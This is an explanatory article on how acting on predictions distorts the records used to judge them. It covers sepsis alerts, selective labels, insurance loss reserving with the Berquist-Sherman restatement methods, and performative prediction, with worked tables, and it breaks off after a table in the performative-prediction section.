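# Judging Predictive Models That Change the Outcomes They Predict

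## How acting on a prediction changes the data that judge it

A predictive model estimates something that nobody knows yet, such as whether a patient will go into septic shock tonight, whether a borrower will repay a loan, or how much an insurer will finally pay for last year's accidents. The usual way to judge such a model is to record what happens and compare it with the prediction. Hospitals, banks and insurers judge their own models this way, and so do the regulators and auditors who oversee them. The method is sound for many predictions, such as rain forecasts, because the prediction doesn't affect the outcome.

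When people act on a prediction before the outcome occurs, they can change the outcome used to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. If clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and prevent the drop, the patient's record shows a high-risk prediction and no event, just as it would after a false alarm.

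The observed outcome is what happened after people could act on the prediction; in this case, the patient stayed well. The outcome without the model, also called the counterfactual outcome, is what would have happened if nobody had issued a prediction. The two outcomes are the same for a rain forecast but may differ on the ward, where only the observed outcome is recorded.

### Three ways the records change

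Acting on a prediction most directly changes the outcome itself. The blood-pressure warning is a self-defeating prediction because it prompts action that makes the predicted event less likely. A self-fulfilling prediction prompts action that makes the event more likely. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a costly and risky treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. A model trained on past records gives a stem-cell transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients above 10%, so this patient goes without it and dies, and the death counts as a correct prediction. When developers retrain the model on records that include many such deaths, its estimate for similar patients falls to 0%. ECMO machines may improve in the meantime, but nobody will find out whether they could save these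 patients.

Both cases are hypothetical, but there is trial evidence that alerts can change treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised project involving 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An early-warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3.

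A prediction can also determine whether anyone observes an outcome, without changing the outcome itself. A bank that refuses a loan because of a low credit score never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the same happens with bail. A defendant in pretrial detention cannot miss the trial or commit another crime in the community, so the detention produces no evidence about whether the judge's fear was right. Computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels, where a "label" is a recorded outcome. The diagnostic version has an older name in medicine, verification bias, and occurs because doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the statistical work on the resulting errors back to 1983.

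Missing outcomes can seriously damage a model even when its predictions change nobody's behaviour. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a toy population in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Their example can be read as lending to two types of applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender starts with a model that slightly favours the type that makes up a tenth of applicants, and accepts only that type. If the lender then retrains on the accepted loans alone, every example is a favoured applicant who repaid, and retraining pushes the preference to the most extreme value the model allows. With outcomes for every applicant, the same procedure would have removed the preference.

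Finally, a prediction can itself become part of the data. When someone reports an injury claim, the insurer sets aside an amount for it, called the case reserve, which stays on its books until the claim closes. Traditionally, an adjuster or a formula set this amount. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2008) proposed using predictive models to set the initial reserve from the characteristics of the claim. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, property and casualty insurers have since reported using AI to estimate the final cost of claims. Actuaries also use case reserves to estimate an insurer's total claim costs. An insurer that changes its reserving model therefore changes the data against which it will measure later years, even though payments to claimants stay the same. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes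 a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns of a similar problem in hospitals, where a change in when staff order investigations, or in how they record them, can alter the relation between a model's inputs and its target.

These effects can overlap. A bank may refuse some applicants and charge others a higher interest rate, which itself makes default more likely, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the formal theory of models that change the data they predict. Gross and Shroyer (2022), in *Predictive Modeling Approach to Case Reserves*, list "benchmark for negotiation" among the ways claims departments use case reserves, so a model's reserve figure may well influence the settlement too.

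### What alerts do to the accuracy measures

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, a model raises an alert for 200. Without the model, 100 of those 200 would suffer septic shock, and so would 40 of the other 800. With the model, staff see the alerts and treat the 200, which prevents 50 of the 100 cases.

| | Without the model | With alerts and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, then shock | 100 | 50 |
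| Alert, no shock | 100 | 150 |
| No alert, then shock | 40 | 40 |
| No alert, no shock | 760 | 760 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 25% |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 56% |
| Specificity | 88% | 84% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 95% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that the event follows. It falls from 100 of 200 without the model to 50 of 200 with it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event for whom the model raised an alert. It falls from 100 of 140 to 50 of 90, because the 40 cases that the model missed make up a larger share of events once treatment has prevented 50 of those it caught. Specificity is the share of event-free patients who had no alert, and negative predictive value is the share of patients without an alert who stayed free of the event.

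These measures are easy to confuse and serve different people. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that sensitivity and specificity are of no use for deciding on treatment, since they give the probability of a test result when it is already known whether the patient is ill. A clinician has the test result and wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill, which the predictive values give. Sensitivity is still useful to an overseer worried about missed cases.

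The remaining measures, discrimination and calibration, concern the model's scores. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the event above patients who do not. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here the model has only two scores, alert and no alert, and the treatment lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.70. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies that follow. If the model gave every patient with an alert a 50% risk and everyone else 5%, it was perfectly calibrated without the treatment. With the treatment, the 50% group has the event 25% of the time, so the model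 appears to overestimate their risk.

The model is the same in both columns. It raises the same 200 alerts and ranks the 1,000 patients in the same order. If the treatment had prevented all 100 cases, both positive predictive value and sensitivity would have dropped to zero.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, ran a version of this experiment on the records behind a published hospital model. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they relabelled the patient, with a chosen probability, as treated. If a relabelled patient had suffered the event, they deleted the event with a second chosen probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUC dropped markedly, although the model's true predictive performance did not change. In further simulations, a rise of 16 percentage points in the chance of treatment biased observed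 sensitivity by about 40% and positive predictive value by about 65%, relative to their true values. They also showed that negative predictive value stays accurate, as it does in the table, provided that the model affects care only through its alerts. That condition fails if clinicians become less vigilant when they see no alert.

A self-fulfilling prediction instead makes the model look better. If staff take the alert to mean that care is futile and hold back treatment, and 150 of the 200 patients go into shock as a result, positive predictive value rises to 75% and sensitivity to 79%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* studies models that do harm in this way without any loss of measured performance, and finds that a fall in discrimination after deployment can indicate benefit.

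Hidden outcomes also distort the same measures. If the hospital tested for the disease only after an alert, it would never find the 40 cases among the other 800 patients, and sensitivity would appear to be 100%. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that discarding the treated patients replaces one bias with another, because staff rarely choose at random whom to treat and the remaining patients are not typical.

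This makes real monitoring figures hard to interpret. *From model failure to system harm* reports that positive predictive value fell and false positives rose over time in a model that the US Veterans Health Administration deployed nationally. Either effective treatment of the flagged patients or an outdated model would produce that pattern.

### Why faster payment can look like bigger losses

Insurers also have to wait years for the outcome. *Claims Reserving*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives indicative figures for how quickly they pay claims. For homeowners' claims, insurers have paid 55% of the cost by the end of the first year and 90% by the end of the second. For liability cover, they pay 10% in the first year and have paid only 45% in total after five years. They must still estimate the whole cost every time they close their books.

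Actuaries start from a development triangle, a table of claims by year of origin and by age. Friedland (2010), in *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, a textbook for actuarial students, gives a small one for payments on car accidents, in billions of dollars:

| Year of accident | Paid by 12 months | Paid by 24 months | Paid by 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 100 | 150 | 170 |
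| 2007 | 110 | 161 | |
| 2008 | 115 | | |

The chain-ladder method fills in the blank cells, which represent future dates, by assuming that payments for recent years will grow as those for earlier years did. Between 12 and 24 months, payments for 2006 and 2007 together grew from 210 to 311, a factor of 1.481. Between 24 and 36 months, payments for 2006 grew from 150 to 170, a factor of 1.133. Multiplying the 115 for 2008 by both factors gives about 193 at 36 months, and one more factor would allow for what the insurers pay after that.

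The same arithmetic works on paid losses, which are payments to date, and on incurred losses, which are payments to date plus case reserves. (Friedland prefers to call the latter "reported claims", because "incurred" leaves readers unsure whether the figure covers accidents that nobody has reported yet.)

Suppose an insurer has for years paid 400 of every 1,000 of eventual claim costs in the first year, so its factor from first-year payments to the final total is 2.5. It then installs software of the kind that the American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) describes, which sorts incoming claims, routes the simple ones to fast settlement and can pay small ones automatically. First-year payments rise to 500. The claims will still cost 1,000 in total, but the chain ladder multiplies 500 by 2.5 and projects 1,250. An actuary who doesn't know about the software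 will reserve 750 for future payments, though only 500 will be needed.

Incurred losses offer a partial check. Suppose the insurer used to hold case reserves of 400 at the end of the first year, so that incurred losses were 800 and the factor to the final total was 1.25. If the software only moves 100 from reserves to payments, incurred losses stay at 800 and the projection is still correct at 1,000. But if a new model also sets reserves of 400 on the open claims, where adjusters would have set 300, incurred losses rise to 900 and the projection to 1,125. The paid and incurred projections are then both too high, and an actuary could wrongly take their agreement as confirmation that costs are rising.

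In both cases, the problem is a change in the figures rather than their level. Gross (2024), in *The Development and Use of Claim Life Cycle Model*, remarks that most actuaries are comfortable with case reserves that are too low or too high, as long as the overall degree of error stays constant. Unnoticed changes in the degree of error or the speed of settlement lead to wrong estimates. Gross and Shroyer recall the actuary's traditional plea to the claims department, "Don't change things!", and call it unrealistic.

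Supervisors face the same ambiguity when they assess an insurer from outside. In the example, faster settlement raises the ratio of paid losses to case reserves from 1 (400 to 400) to about 1.7 (500 to 300). A high ratio can also mean that an insurer is reserving too little. Claus and Wiltshire (2025), in *From magnifying glass to drone*, report that the Bank of England saw a rising ratio of this kind in British insurers' general liability business. After looking at individual firms and other measures, they attributed much of the rise to quicker settlement since the pandemic and rejected the suspicion that reserves were weak, but promised to keep watching.

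### What an overseer may be asking

"Is the model accurate?" can stand for three questions, and the hospital example gives each a different answer.

Half of the patients with an alert would have gone into shock without it, as the model predicted. A clinician choosing whom to treat needs to know whether a forecast is right in this sense, and the answer depends on what care the forecast assumes. Van Geloven et al. (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, therefore want developers to state the treatment conditions under which their predictions hold.

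The forecast is wrong about the world in which it is used, because only a quarter of those patients went into shock. Accuracy about that world matters to anyone who must plan for what will happen, such as a manager allocating intensive-care beds or an insurer deciding how much money to hold for claims that its current staff and software will settle.

Accuracy measures do not show whether using a model helped. In the example, using the model spared 50 people, but that number appears in neither column of accuracy measures. If a ward used the same model with a useless treatment, the positive predictive value would still be 50%, but nobody would benefit. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes that the same model with the same alert threshold can produce different results in different places, because clinicians modify its recommendations and do not always carry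 out the treatments they intend. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* treats a model that triggers action as part of an intervention, to be judged by whether the whole workflow improves outcomes. The sepsis project with 598 patients measured something of this kind. Over 28 days, patients in the group with the flag and the pharmacist's message spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 under standard care. This is evidence that the flag and message together helped, but it does not show how good the forecasts were.

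Weightmans, a British law firm promoting its own reserving model, compared the initial reserves on 63 insurance cases with the damages later paid. The reserves totalled £39.67 million, about 17% more than the £33.77 million paid in damages. But negotiators had the reserves, which may have affected the damages, so the comparison doesn't show what the cases would have cost under other reserves or whether the model saved anyone money.

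Practitioners and researchers have developed five answers to the measurement problem, which suit different questions. Actuaries restate old records on today's basis, and theorists score a prediction in the world it helped to make; both want a forecast that is sound for the world as it now operates. A third method estimates what would have happened without the model, and so how accurate the forecast would have been in that case. A fourth withholds some predictions at random, which lets an overseer observe directly what happens without them and can also show whether the predictions helped. The fifth judges a model by its effect on people, which measures whether it helped but can leave its accuracy unmeasured.

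## Restating old records on today's basis

When an insurer starts to pay claims faster, its actuary can restate the old records as if it had always paid at the new speed. In the earlier example, software raised first-year payments from 400 to 500 out of an eventual 1,000, and the chain ladder wrongly projected 1,250 because it still multiplied by 2.5. If the actuary can work out that first-year payments for each older year would also have been 500 with the software, replacing the actual 400s with these hypothetical 500s lowers the factor to 2 and corrects the projection to 1,000.

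The classic methods for restating old records on today's basis come from *Loss Reserve Adequacy Testing* (Berquist and Sherman, 1977). The near collapse of GEICO, a large American car insurer, prompted the work, as Sherman recalled a third of a century later in *Updating the Berquist Sherman Paper*. Around 1971 GEICO's head of claims became its president. Managers judged adjusters by comparing final settlements with case reserves, so the new president expected lower reserves to produce cheaper settlements. GEICO changed its standard for a reserve from the most likely settlement to the lowest amount for which the claim could reasonably settle. Incurred losses then looked reassuringly low. GEICO estimated its reserves from incurred losses alone, went six years without raising its prices in a time of high inflation, and grew very quickly. Consultants who reviewed the reserves for the end of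 1975 found a shortfall of $500 million, as much as the company's whole surplus.

The consultants had also projected paid losses, which the new standard did not affect. Berquist and Sherman recommend looking for such unaffected data first. For example, if the claims department has changed its definition of a claim, an actuary can use the amount of insurance in force instead of the number of claims. They turn to restating old records when the problem can't be solved by using other data or regrouping the existing data.

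Restating old records is most justified soon after a change, when the insurer has too few new records to use alone. For liability claims, collecting enough would take many years. The insurer can still learn much of what it needs from the old records, such as how many claims arrive late and how much more the slow ones cost. Only the part that changed needs correcting, and someone in the claims department probably knows what it was.

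### Rebuilding the case reserves

The first worked example covers a medical malpractice insurer from 1969 to 1976. Berquist and Sherman compared its average reserve per open claim at the same age in successive years to find out whether its adjusters had changed how fully they reserved. At 24 months, the average was $11,433 for 1972, $13,785 for 1973, $22,477 for 1974 and $32,160 for 1975. At every age beyond 12 months, the average reserve had grown by about 28 to 34% a year, while payments per closed claim had grown by only about 7 to 14%. They found nothing wrong with the payment figures and judged 30% an unreasonable growth rate for the cost of claims, so they treated the excess as a change in reserving practice.

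The adjustment has four steps, shown here for accidents in 1973 as they stood at 24 months:

1. Choose a yearly trend in the cost of claims. The paper uses 15%, which it obtained by fitting a curve to average payments by calendar year, and which was close to what many other malpractice insurers had experienced.
2. Take the latest reserve per open claim at that age. This is the $32,160 for 1975.
3. Divide by 1.15 for each year further back. Two years back, this gives $24,318, where adjusters had in fact set $13,785.
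4. Multiply by the number of claims open at the time, 1,388, and add the $833,000 already paid. Incurred losses come to $34.6 million instead of the recorded $20.0 million.

The same steps change the figure for these claims a year later only slightly, from $50.1 million to $49.7 million. The cost of 1973 accidents therefore appeared to grow by 151% between 24 and 36 months in the original records, compared with 44% in the restated ones. A chain ladder fitted to the original records would have applied the inflated growth to recent years, whose reserves were already at the fuller level.

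Friedland notes that starting from the latest reserves is practical because it leaves the latest incurred losses, to which the actuary applies the factors, exactly as recorded. It also makes the level of reserving constant throughout the restated history, though not necessarily adequate. Sherman insisted on this distinction in *Reserving the Berquist-Sherman Way*, a roundtable of actuaries chaired by Schwartz (2002). If adjusters now reserve too little, the restated history will be under-reserved throughout, and the factors calculated from it should largely make up for the shortfall.

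### Allowing for a change in the pace of settlement

The second adjustment, for paid losses, relies on the settlement rate, which is the number of claims closed by a given age divided by the total the insurer expects for that year, including claims not yet reported. In the example, a car insurer had closed 52% of the bodily injury claims expected for 1969 by 12 months, but only 43% of those for 1976. By 36 months, it had closed 92% for 1969 and 89% for 1974. An actuary who ignored this slowdown would mistake the smaller early payments of recent years for smaller losses.

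Berquist and Sherman take the latest settlement rate at each age as the standard and ask how much the insurer would have paid in earlier years at that rate. For 1969 accidents, the insurer expected 7,822 claims in total. The latest rate at 36 months is 88.55%, so the target is 6,926 closed claims. The insurer had closed 7,192 by then and paid $7,496,000. A year earlier, it had closed 6,616 and paid $5,398,000. The target lies between the two, and they still need to find how much the insurer had paid when it closed claim number 6,926.

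A straight line between the two points would give about $6,527,000. But small claims tend to close first, so each further closure costs more than the last, and the paper uses an exponential curve:

paid losses = a × e^(b × closed claims)

This curve fits the 1969 records very closely, with a coefficient of determination above 0.995 (1 would be a perfect fit). Running it through the two known points gives

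5,398,000 × (7,496,000 / 5,398,000)^(310/576) ≈ 6,441,000,

where 310 is the number of closures from the first point to the target and 576 the number from the first point to the second. The restated history therefore shows $6,441,000 paid at 36 months instead of $7,496,000. Total payments by 96 months were $10,256,000 and stay as they are, so growth after 36 months rises from 37% to 59%. Applied to recent years, the higher growth makes up for the slower payments.

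This insurer's adjusters had also been setting fuller reserves for four years, so Berquist and Sherman expected the ordinary incurred projection to be too high and the ordinary paid projection to be too low. The two adjustments lowered the incurred estimate and raised the paid one. In the malpractice example, where settlement had sped up, the adjustments lowered both estimates.

| Estimated unpaid claims, $ million | Malpractice, original | Malpractice, restated | Motor injury, original | Motor injury, restated |
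|---|---|---|---|---|
| From incurred losses | 747 | 430 | 43.5 | 40.6 |
| From paid losses | 569 | 466 | 35.3 | 42.5 |
| Gap between them | 178 | 36 | 8.2 | 1.9 |

The gap shrank by 80% for malpractice and by 76% for motor injury. For malpractice, both restated estimates are lower than either original estimate. An actuary who averaged the two original estimates would have held over $650 million, far outside the paper's range of reasonable estimates.

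### What agreement between the estimates is worth

The narrowing gap between the two projections is the paper's main evidence that the adjustments work. It is suggestive, because if an operational change pushes two projections apart, a correct adjustment for it should bring them back together. But two projections can agree and both be wrong. When the paper appeared, the malpractice insurer had paid only about $90 million on these claims, so nobody could compare either projection with the final cost.

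The restated estimate depends most on the trend. Thorne (1978), in a discussion of *Loss Reserve Adequacy Testing*, pointed out that lowering it from the 30% implied by the adjusters' reserves to the chosen 15% accounts for the whole fall in the incurred estimate, from about $750 million to $430 million. Repeating the paper's calculation with a trend of 20% instead of 15% raises the estimate to about $520 million, and a trend of roughly 17% would have made the two restated malpractice estimates coincide. An actuary can therefore make the estimates agree through the choice of trend, even unintentionally.

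The data also don't show which trend is right. Malpractice insurers pay slowly. Thorne puts payments in the first two years at less than 3% of the final cost, and in the first five at less than 30%. More than 70% of the claims in the example closed without any payment. If that share varies from year to year, the average payment per closed claim will rise or fall even when the cost of a successful claim stays the same. The 15% trend came from claims that closed with a payment, while the 7 to 14% range came from all closed claims. Thorne argued that any figure would be very uncertain and would make the reserve uncertain too, but did not argue for another figure. The documentation for a current open-source version of the method, chainladder-python's *BerquistSherman Adjustment*, likewise calls the trend a key and highly sensitive assumption.

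The paid projection is weak evidence here anyway. By the end of 1976, the insurer had paid $209,000 on that year's accidents, and the original paid projection multiplied this by more than 500 to estimate a final cost of $112 million. Friedland, who reworks the same data in the textbook, says this makes the paid method unreliable here, and that an actuary who sees estimates so far apart should look for other methods and more information.

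The settlement-rate adjustment assumes that an insurer which has closed a larger share of its claims has also paid a larger share of their cost. Thorne constructed a counterexample in which each year brings fewer small claims and more large ones. The share of claims closed within 12 months falls from 50% for 1973 to 42% for 1976, which looks like a slowdown in settlement, but the share of the cost paid within 12 months rises from 11.1% to 11.6%. The true final cost for 1976 is $1,494 million. The ordinary paid projection is $1,560 million, 4% too high, and the adjustment raises it to $2,058 million, 38% too high.

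Berquist and Sherman had recommended separating claims by size when a claims department changes its priorities, which would deal with much of this problem. Many insurers could not follow the advice, and as late as 2002, Sherman told Schwartz that few even had a good history of claims by size.

Both adjustments also assume that the change in operations did not affect the final cost of each claim. If low reserves lead negotiators to settle for less, as GEICO's president hoped, restating will not capture the saving. The final payments for older years come from more expensive settlements, so factors calculated from them will include the old, higher cost in the forecast. The methods are therefore better suited to changes in when an insurer pays or how it records a claim than to changes in how much it pays.

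Even so, the unadjusted records are no safer when operations really have changed. Thorne told Schwartz that over 90% of reserve studies need neither adjustment, but that the adjustments can be critical in the rest, and described a recent case in which the true reserve was double the unadjusted estimates. Sherman had meanwhile become more cautious, and took the results "with a grain of salt". Sherman's slides even suggest applying only part of an adjustment, or more than all of it, if the full one produces a strange-looking history. This may be sensible for an experienced actuary, but it adds another number that the actuary has to choose.

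### Restating each claim separately

The case-reserve adjustment takes the average reserve from one accident year and applies it to all earlier years at the same age. If that year's injuries were unusually mild, every restated figure in the column will be too low. Decker (2012), in *A GLM-Based Approach to Adjusting for Changes in Case Reserve Adequacy*, calls the resulting factors "wavy". In a simulated example, the average reserve for the sixth year of age came from 2004, when claims were mild. The restated losses shrank by 16% between the fifth and sixth years and then grew by 14% between the sixth and seventh. If the new reserving practice had been in force throughout, they would have fallen by about 4% in each interval.

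Decker's remedy is to restate claims one at a time. The actuary fits a regression to all claims open today, predicting each claim's case reserve from its characteristics, which in the example are the accident year, the type of injury, and the claimant's sex and age. The fitted regression describes how the claims department reserves now. The actuary applies it to every claim open at each past date, using the information as it stood then, and adds up the results. Because accident year is an input, the regression picks up inflation from the data, and in the example nobody had to choose a trend.

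Since the data were simulated, Decker could compare both methods with the true final costs. The regression underestimated the total by about 8% and the original method by about 10%. We can conclude little from this about which is better. The regression used the same characteristics that had generated the claims, which Decker says may be unfair to the original method. But the printed calculation also omits the payments for one cell of the regression's triangle, which lowers the regression's estimates. Decker expects the regression to help most with rare, expensive claims, where averages vary a great deal, but insurers have the least data for fitting a regression to those claims.

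Restating claim by claim is a natural choice when software sets the reserves. In 2002, Thorne mentioned to Schwartz that most large commercial insurers were already sending workers' compensation data to a company called HNC, whose "artificial intelligence" software returned estimates to help adjusters set reserves. *Censored Heteroscedastic Extremes* (2026) describes a case reserve as the best guess of "a case worker or AI model". An insurer that replaces one reserving model with another can run the new model on the old claims instead of estimating its new practice from a regression. To do this, it needs the claim files as they stood at each date. It must also check that the developers did not train the new model on how those claims ended, or the restated reserves will be more accurate than any the model can set for new claims.

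### Testing an adjustment on past years

Berquist and Sherman also proposed a check that requires no theory about what had changed. The actuary makes a forecast using only the data available at the end of an earlier year, then compares it with the payments that followed. They tested six ways of projecting the motor-injury payments one year ahead. Five had tended to forecast too little, with median errors between 0.5% and 7.8%, and one had forecast about 2% too much. They then corrected the current projections for these errors. For a method that had typically forecast 5% too little, they divided the one-year forecasts by 0.95, the two-year forecasts by 0.95 squared, and so on.

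The correction raised the average estimate from $35.3 million to $37.9 million, whereas restating for the slower settlement had raised it to $42.5 million. The choice of correction therefore changed the estimate by $4.6 million. Berquist and Sherman warn that such tests can fail, since the changes that caused past errors may not continue. They weighed the results by judgement and selected $40.6 million. Thorne considered the test useful but feared that it could create "unwarranted confidence", because stable past results do not remove uncertainty about the future.

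Marais and Grove (2026), in *Supervising the Chain Ladder*, turn this kind of test into a way of choosing adjustments. Actuaries seldom use the ordinary chain-ladder factors as they stand. They give recent years more weight, smooth out irregularities, or pull the factors towards an industry benchmark, and usually record only the factors they end up with. Marais and Grove give each of these habits a number. Without smoothing, for instance, the benchmark rule is

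factor = (factor from the data + α × benchmark factor) / (1 + α),

so that α = 0 ignores the benchmark and α = 1 gives it equal weight. A computer hides the most recent calendar years, fits the factors to the rest with many combinations of these numbers, and keeps the combination that best predicts what it hid.

Marais and Grove demonstrate the procedure on liability claims at Tennessee Farmers Mutual, a small insurer with erratic data. For incurred losses, the trained α was 5.68, which gives the company's own experience only 15% of the weight before smoothing, and each calendar year counted half as much as the one after it. The claims eventually needed a reserve of $2.9 million. The ordinary chain ladder overestimated it by 87% from incurred losses and by 47% from paid losses, while the trained versions underestimated it by 31% and 1%, respectively. Marais and Grove call the 1% result "spuriously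 close" and warn against reading it as evidence for the method. They picked the dataset to display the technique, which they have not yet compared with actuaries' own choices across many insurers.

Their more important contribution here is to distinguish two kinds of adjustment. An experience adjustment corrects the actuary's reading of the past, for example by discounting a freak year. The actuary can test it on hidden years, because a better reading of the past should predict those years better. A prospective adjustment accounts for an expected difference between the future and the past, so it can't be tested on hidden years, which are also in the past.

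The insurer with the new software shows why. Suppose the software starts work tomorrow, and the actuary correctly expects it to raise first-year payments from 400 to 500 while total payments stay at 1,000. The right factor for the coming year is then 2. But in every hidden year the insurer paid 400 in the first year and 1,000 in total, so the old factor of 2.5 predicts perfectly and the new one falls short by 20%. A computer choosing between them on these results would pick 2.5 by a wide margin. It would keep picking 2.5 until the software had affected several years of records, and by then the insurer would have set its reserves wrongly several times.

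Marais and Grove therefore leave prospective adjustments to the actuary, who must declare them. In the Tennessee example, they suppose that an actuary expects settlement to take about four months longer than before. This raises the paid estimate to $4.5 million, 56% above the eventual cost. They invented the expectation for the demonstration, so the error is not evidence against such judgements in general, but it does show how much an untestable judgement can move a reserve. Declaring the judgement at least lets a reviewer see one stated assumption instead of what might have been a dozen unexplained changes to the factors. Marais and Grove also say that an actuary may still need to correct the records themselves, and refer to Berquist and Sherman for methods.

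### Questioning the claims department

Before restating old records, an actuary has to discover that something changed, and a table of payments may not show it. *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a model's ordinary estimates for each accident year and each age completely absorb a trend that runs through every calendar year. Claim counts and case reserves provide more clues, but the people who handle the claims may already know about the change.

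For this reason, Berquist and Sherman included in their paper a list of questions for managers. They ask the head of claims whether the guidelines for setting reserves have changed in the past five years, whether adjusters have heavier caseloads, whether the rules for closing a claim have changed, and whether the department now settles large claims before small ones. They also request copies of every bulletin announcing a new procedure. They ask data processing managers whether a new computer system has changed how quickly the company processes claims, a question that still applies to an insurer that has just automated its payments. Sherman reports that readers found the list the most useful part of the paper, more useful than either adjustment. By 2007 it had grown from 32 questions to 58.

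Both adjustments depend on counting claims consistently, so the definition of a claim needs particular care. Berquist told Schwartz about a malpractice project in California where it turned out that claims were counted differently in the northern and southern parts of the state.

Sherman also describes a case in which a consultant trusted what the managers said. In workers' compensation, an injured employee must be off work for a set number of days before receiving lost wages. In this case the waiting period fell from five days to two, and the number of claims for lost wages rose by 50%. Presumably most of the additional claims were for short absences, which are cheap and close quickly. The share of claims closed at each age rose sharply, and the average cost per claim fell. Managers said that the company was settling claims much faster and had introduced measures to reduce losses. The consultant,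 who didn't know about the waiting period, adjusted the old payments for the apparent increase in speed, which greatly reduced the projected cost. The falling averages seemed to confirm the result, but the shorter waiting period had caused both the lower averages and the apparent increase in speed. The final estimates were far too low.

Berquist and Sherman tell actuaries to question the opinions they hear in interviews and to look for figures that support or contradict them. Sherman recommends thinking of other explanations for the pattern managers describe, then asking for new breakdowns of the old records that could distinguish between the explanations, even when the company complains about the cost. Middle-level staff may know more than department heads and have less reason to flatter the department. Sherman distrusts "quick, slick answers" and has more faith in people who need to stop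 and think.

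## Scoring a prediction in the world it helped to make

When acting on a forecast changes the outcome, an overseer can judge the forecast by the changed outcome. A manager allocating intensive-care beds needs a forecast that is accurate in this sense. Checking it requires only ordinary records, with no estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

Such a forecast has to allow for people's reactions, which depend on the forecast. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the result. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work, describes the 1954 replies by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections.

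An election forecast may draw voters to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the predicted loser (an underdog effect). Suppose that when a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's vote share, the actual share is R(p). A share can't be below 0 or above 1, so R(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. If R has no jumps, the difference must equal zero at some value of p, and a pollster who publishes that value will be right because it already accounts for how voters react to the forecast.

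This proves that a self-consistent forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. The proof also fails if reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes, as they do when an organisation acts at a threshold. For example, a ward might have a perfectly effective treatment that staff give to everyone if the forecast risk is 50% or more and to nobody otherwise. If all untreated patients fall ill, then nobody falls ill after a forecast of 50% or more and everyone does after a lower one, so no single forecast can come true.

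### The model and the data it produces

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument from one public forecast to models that make predictions about many people. It introduced the distribution map D, which assigns to each possible model θ the distribution of cases and outcomes, D(θ), that would follow if θ were deployed. Conventional machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same for every model.

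A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the penalty for model θ's error on case z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A deployed model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the deployed model produces. Only the test for optimality therefore accounts for how deploying an alternative would change the data.

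Two examples with a single number show how much this matters. In each, the model cannot tell people apart and gives everyone the same forecast p. The loss is the squared error, (outcome − p)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens at rate r, the expected error is

r(1 − r) + (r − p)².

The second term is zero when the forecast equals the rate. The first term measures how unpredictable individual outcomes remain even then, and it is largest, at 0.25, when the event has a 50% chance.

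On a hospital ward, staff treat more patients when the forecast p is higher, so the event rate is 0.6 − 0.5p, or 0.6 without a forecast. At a bank, a higher default forecast p leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the default rate is 0.1 + 0.8p. Both organisations start with a model fitted to outcomes from before they made any forecasts, then repeatedly retrain it by setting the forecast to the latest observed rate.

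| | Ward: forecast | Ward: rate that follows | Ward: expected error | Bank: forecast | Bank: rate that follows | Bank: expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| After 1 retraining | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.270 | 0.180 | 0.244 | 0.189 |
| After 2 | 0.450 | 0.375 | 0.240 | 0.244 | 0.295 | 0.211 |
| After 3 | 0.375 | 0.413 | 0.244 | 0.295 | 0.336 | 0.225 |
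| Once settled | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Lowest possible error | 0.425 | 0.388 | 0.239 | 0 or 1 | 0.100 or 0.900 | 0.100 |

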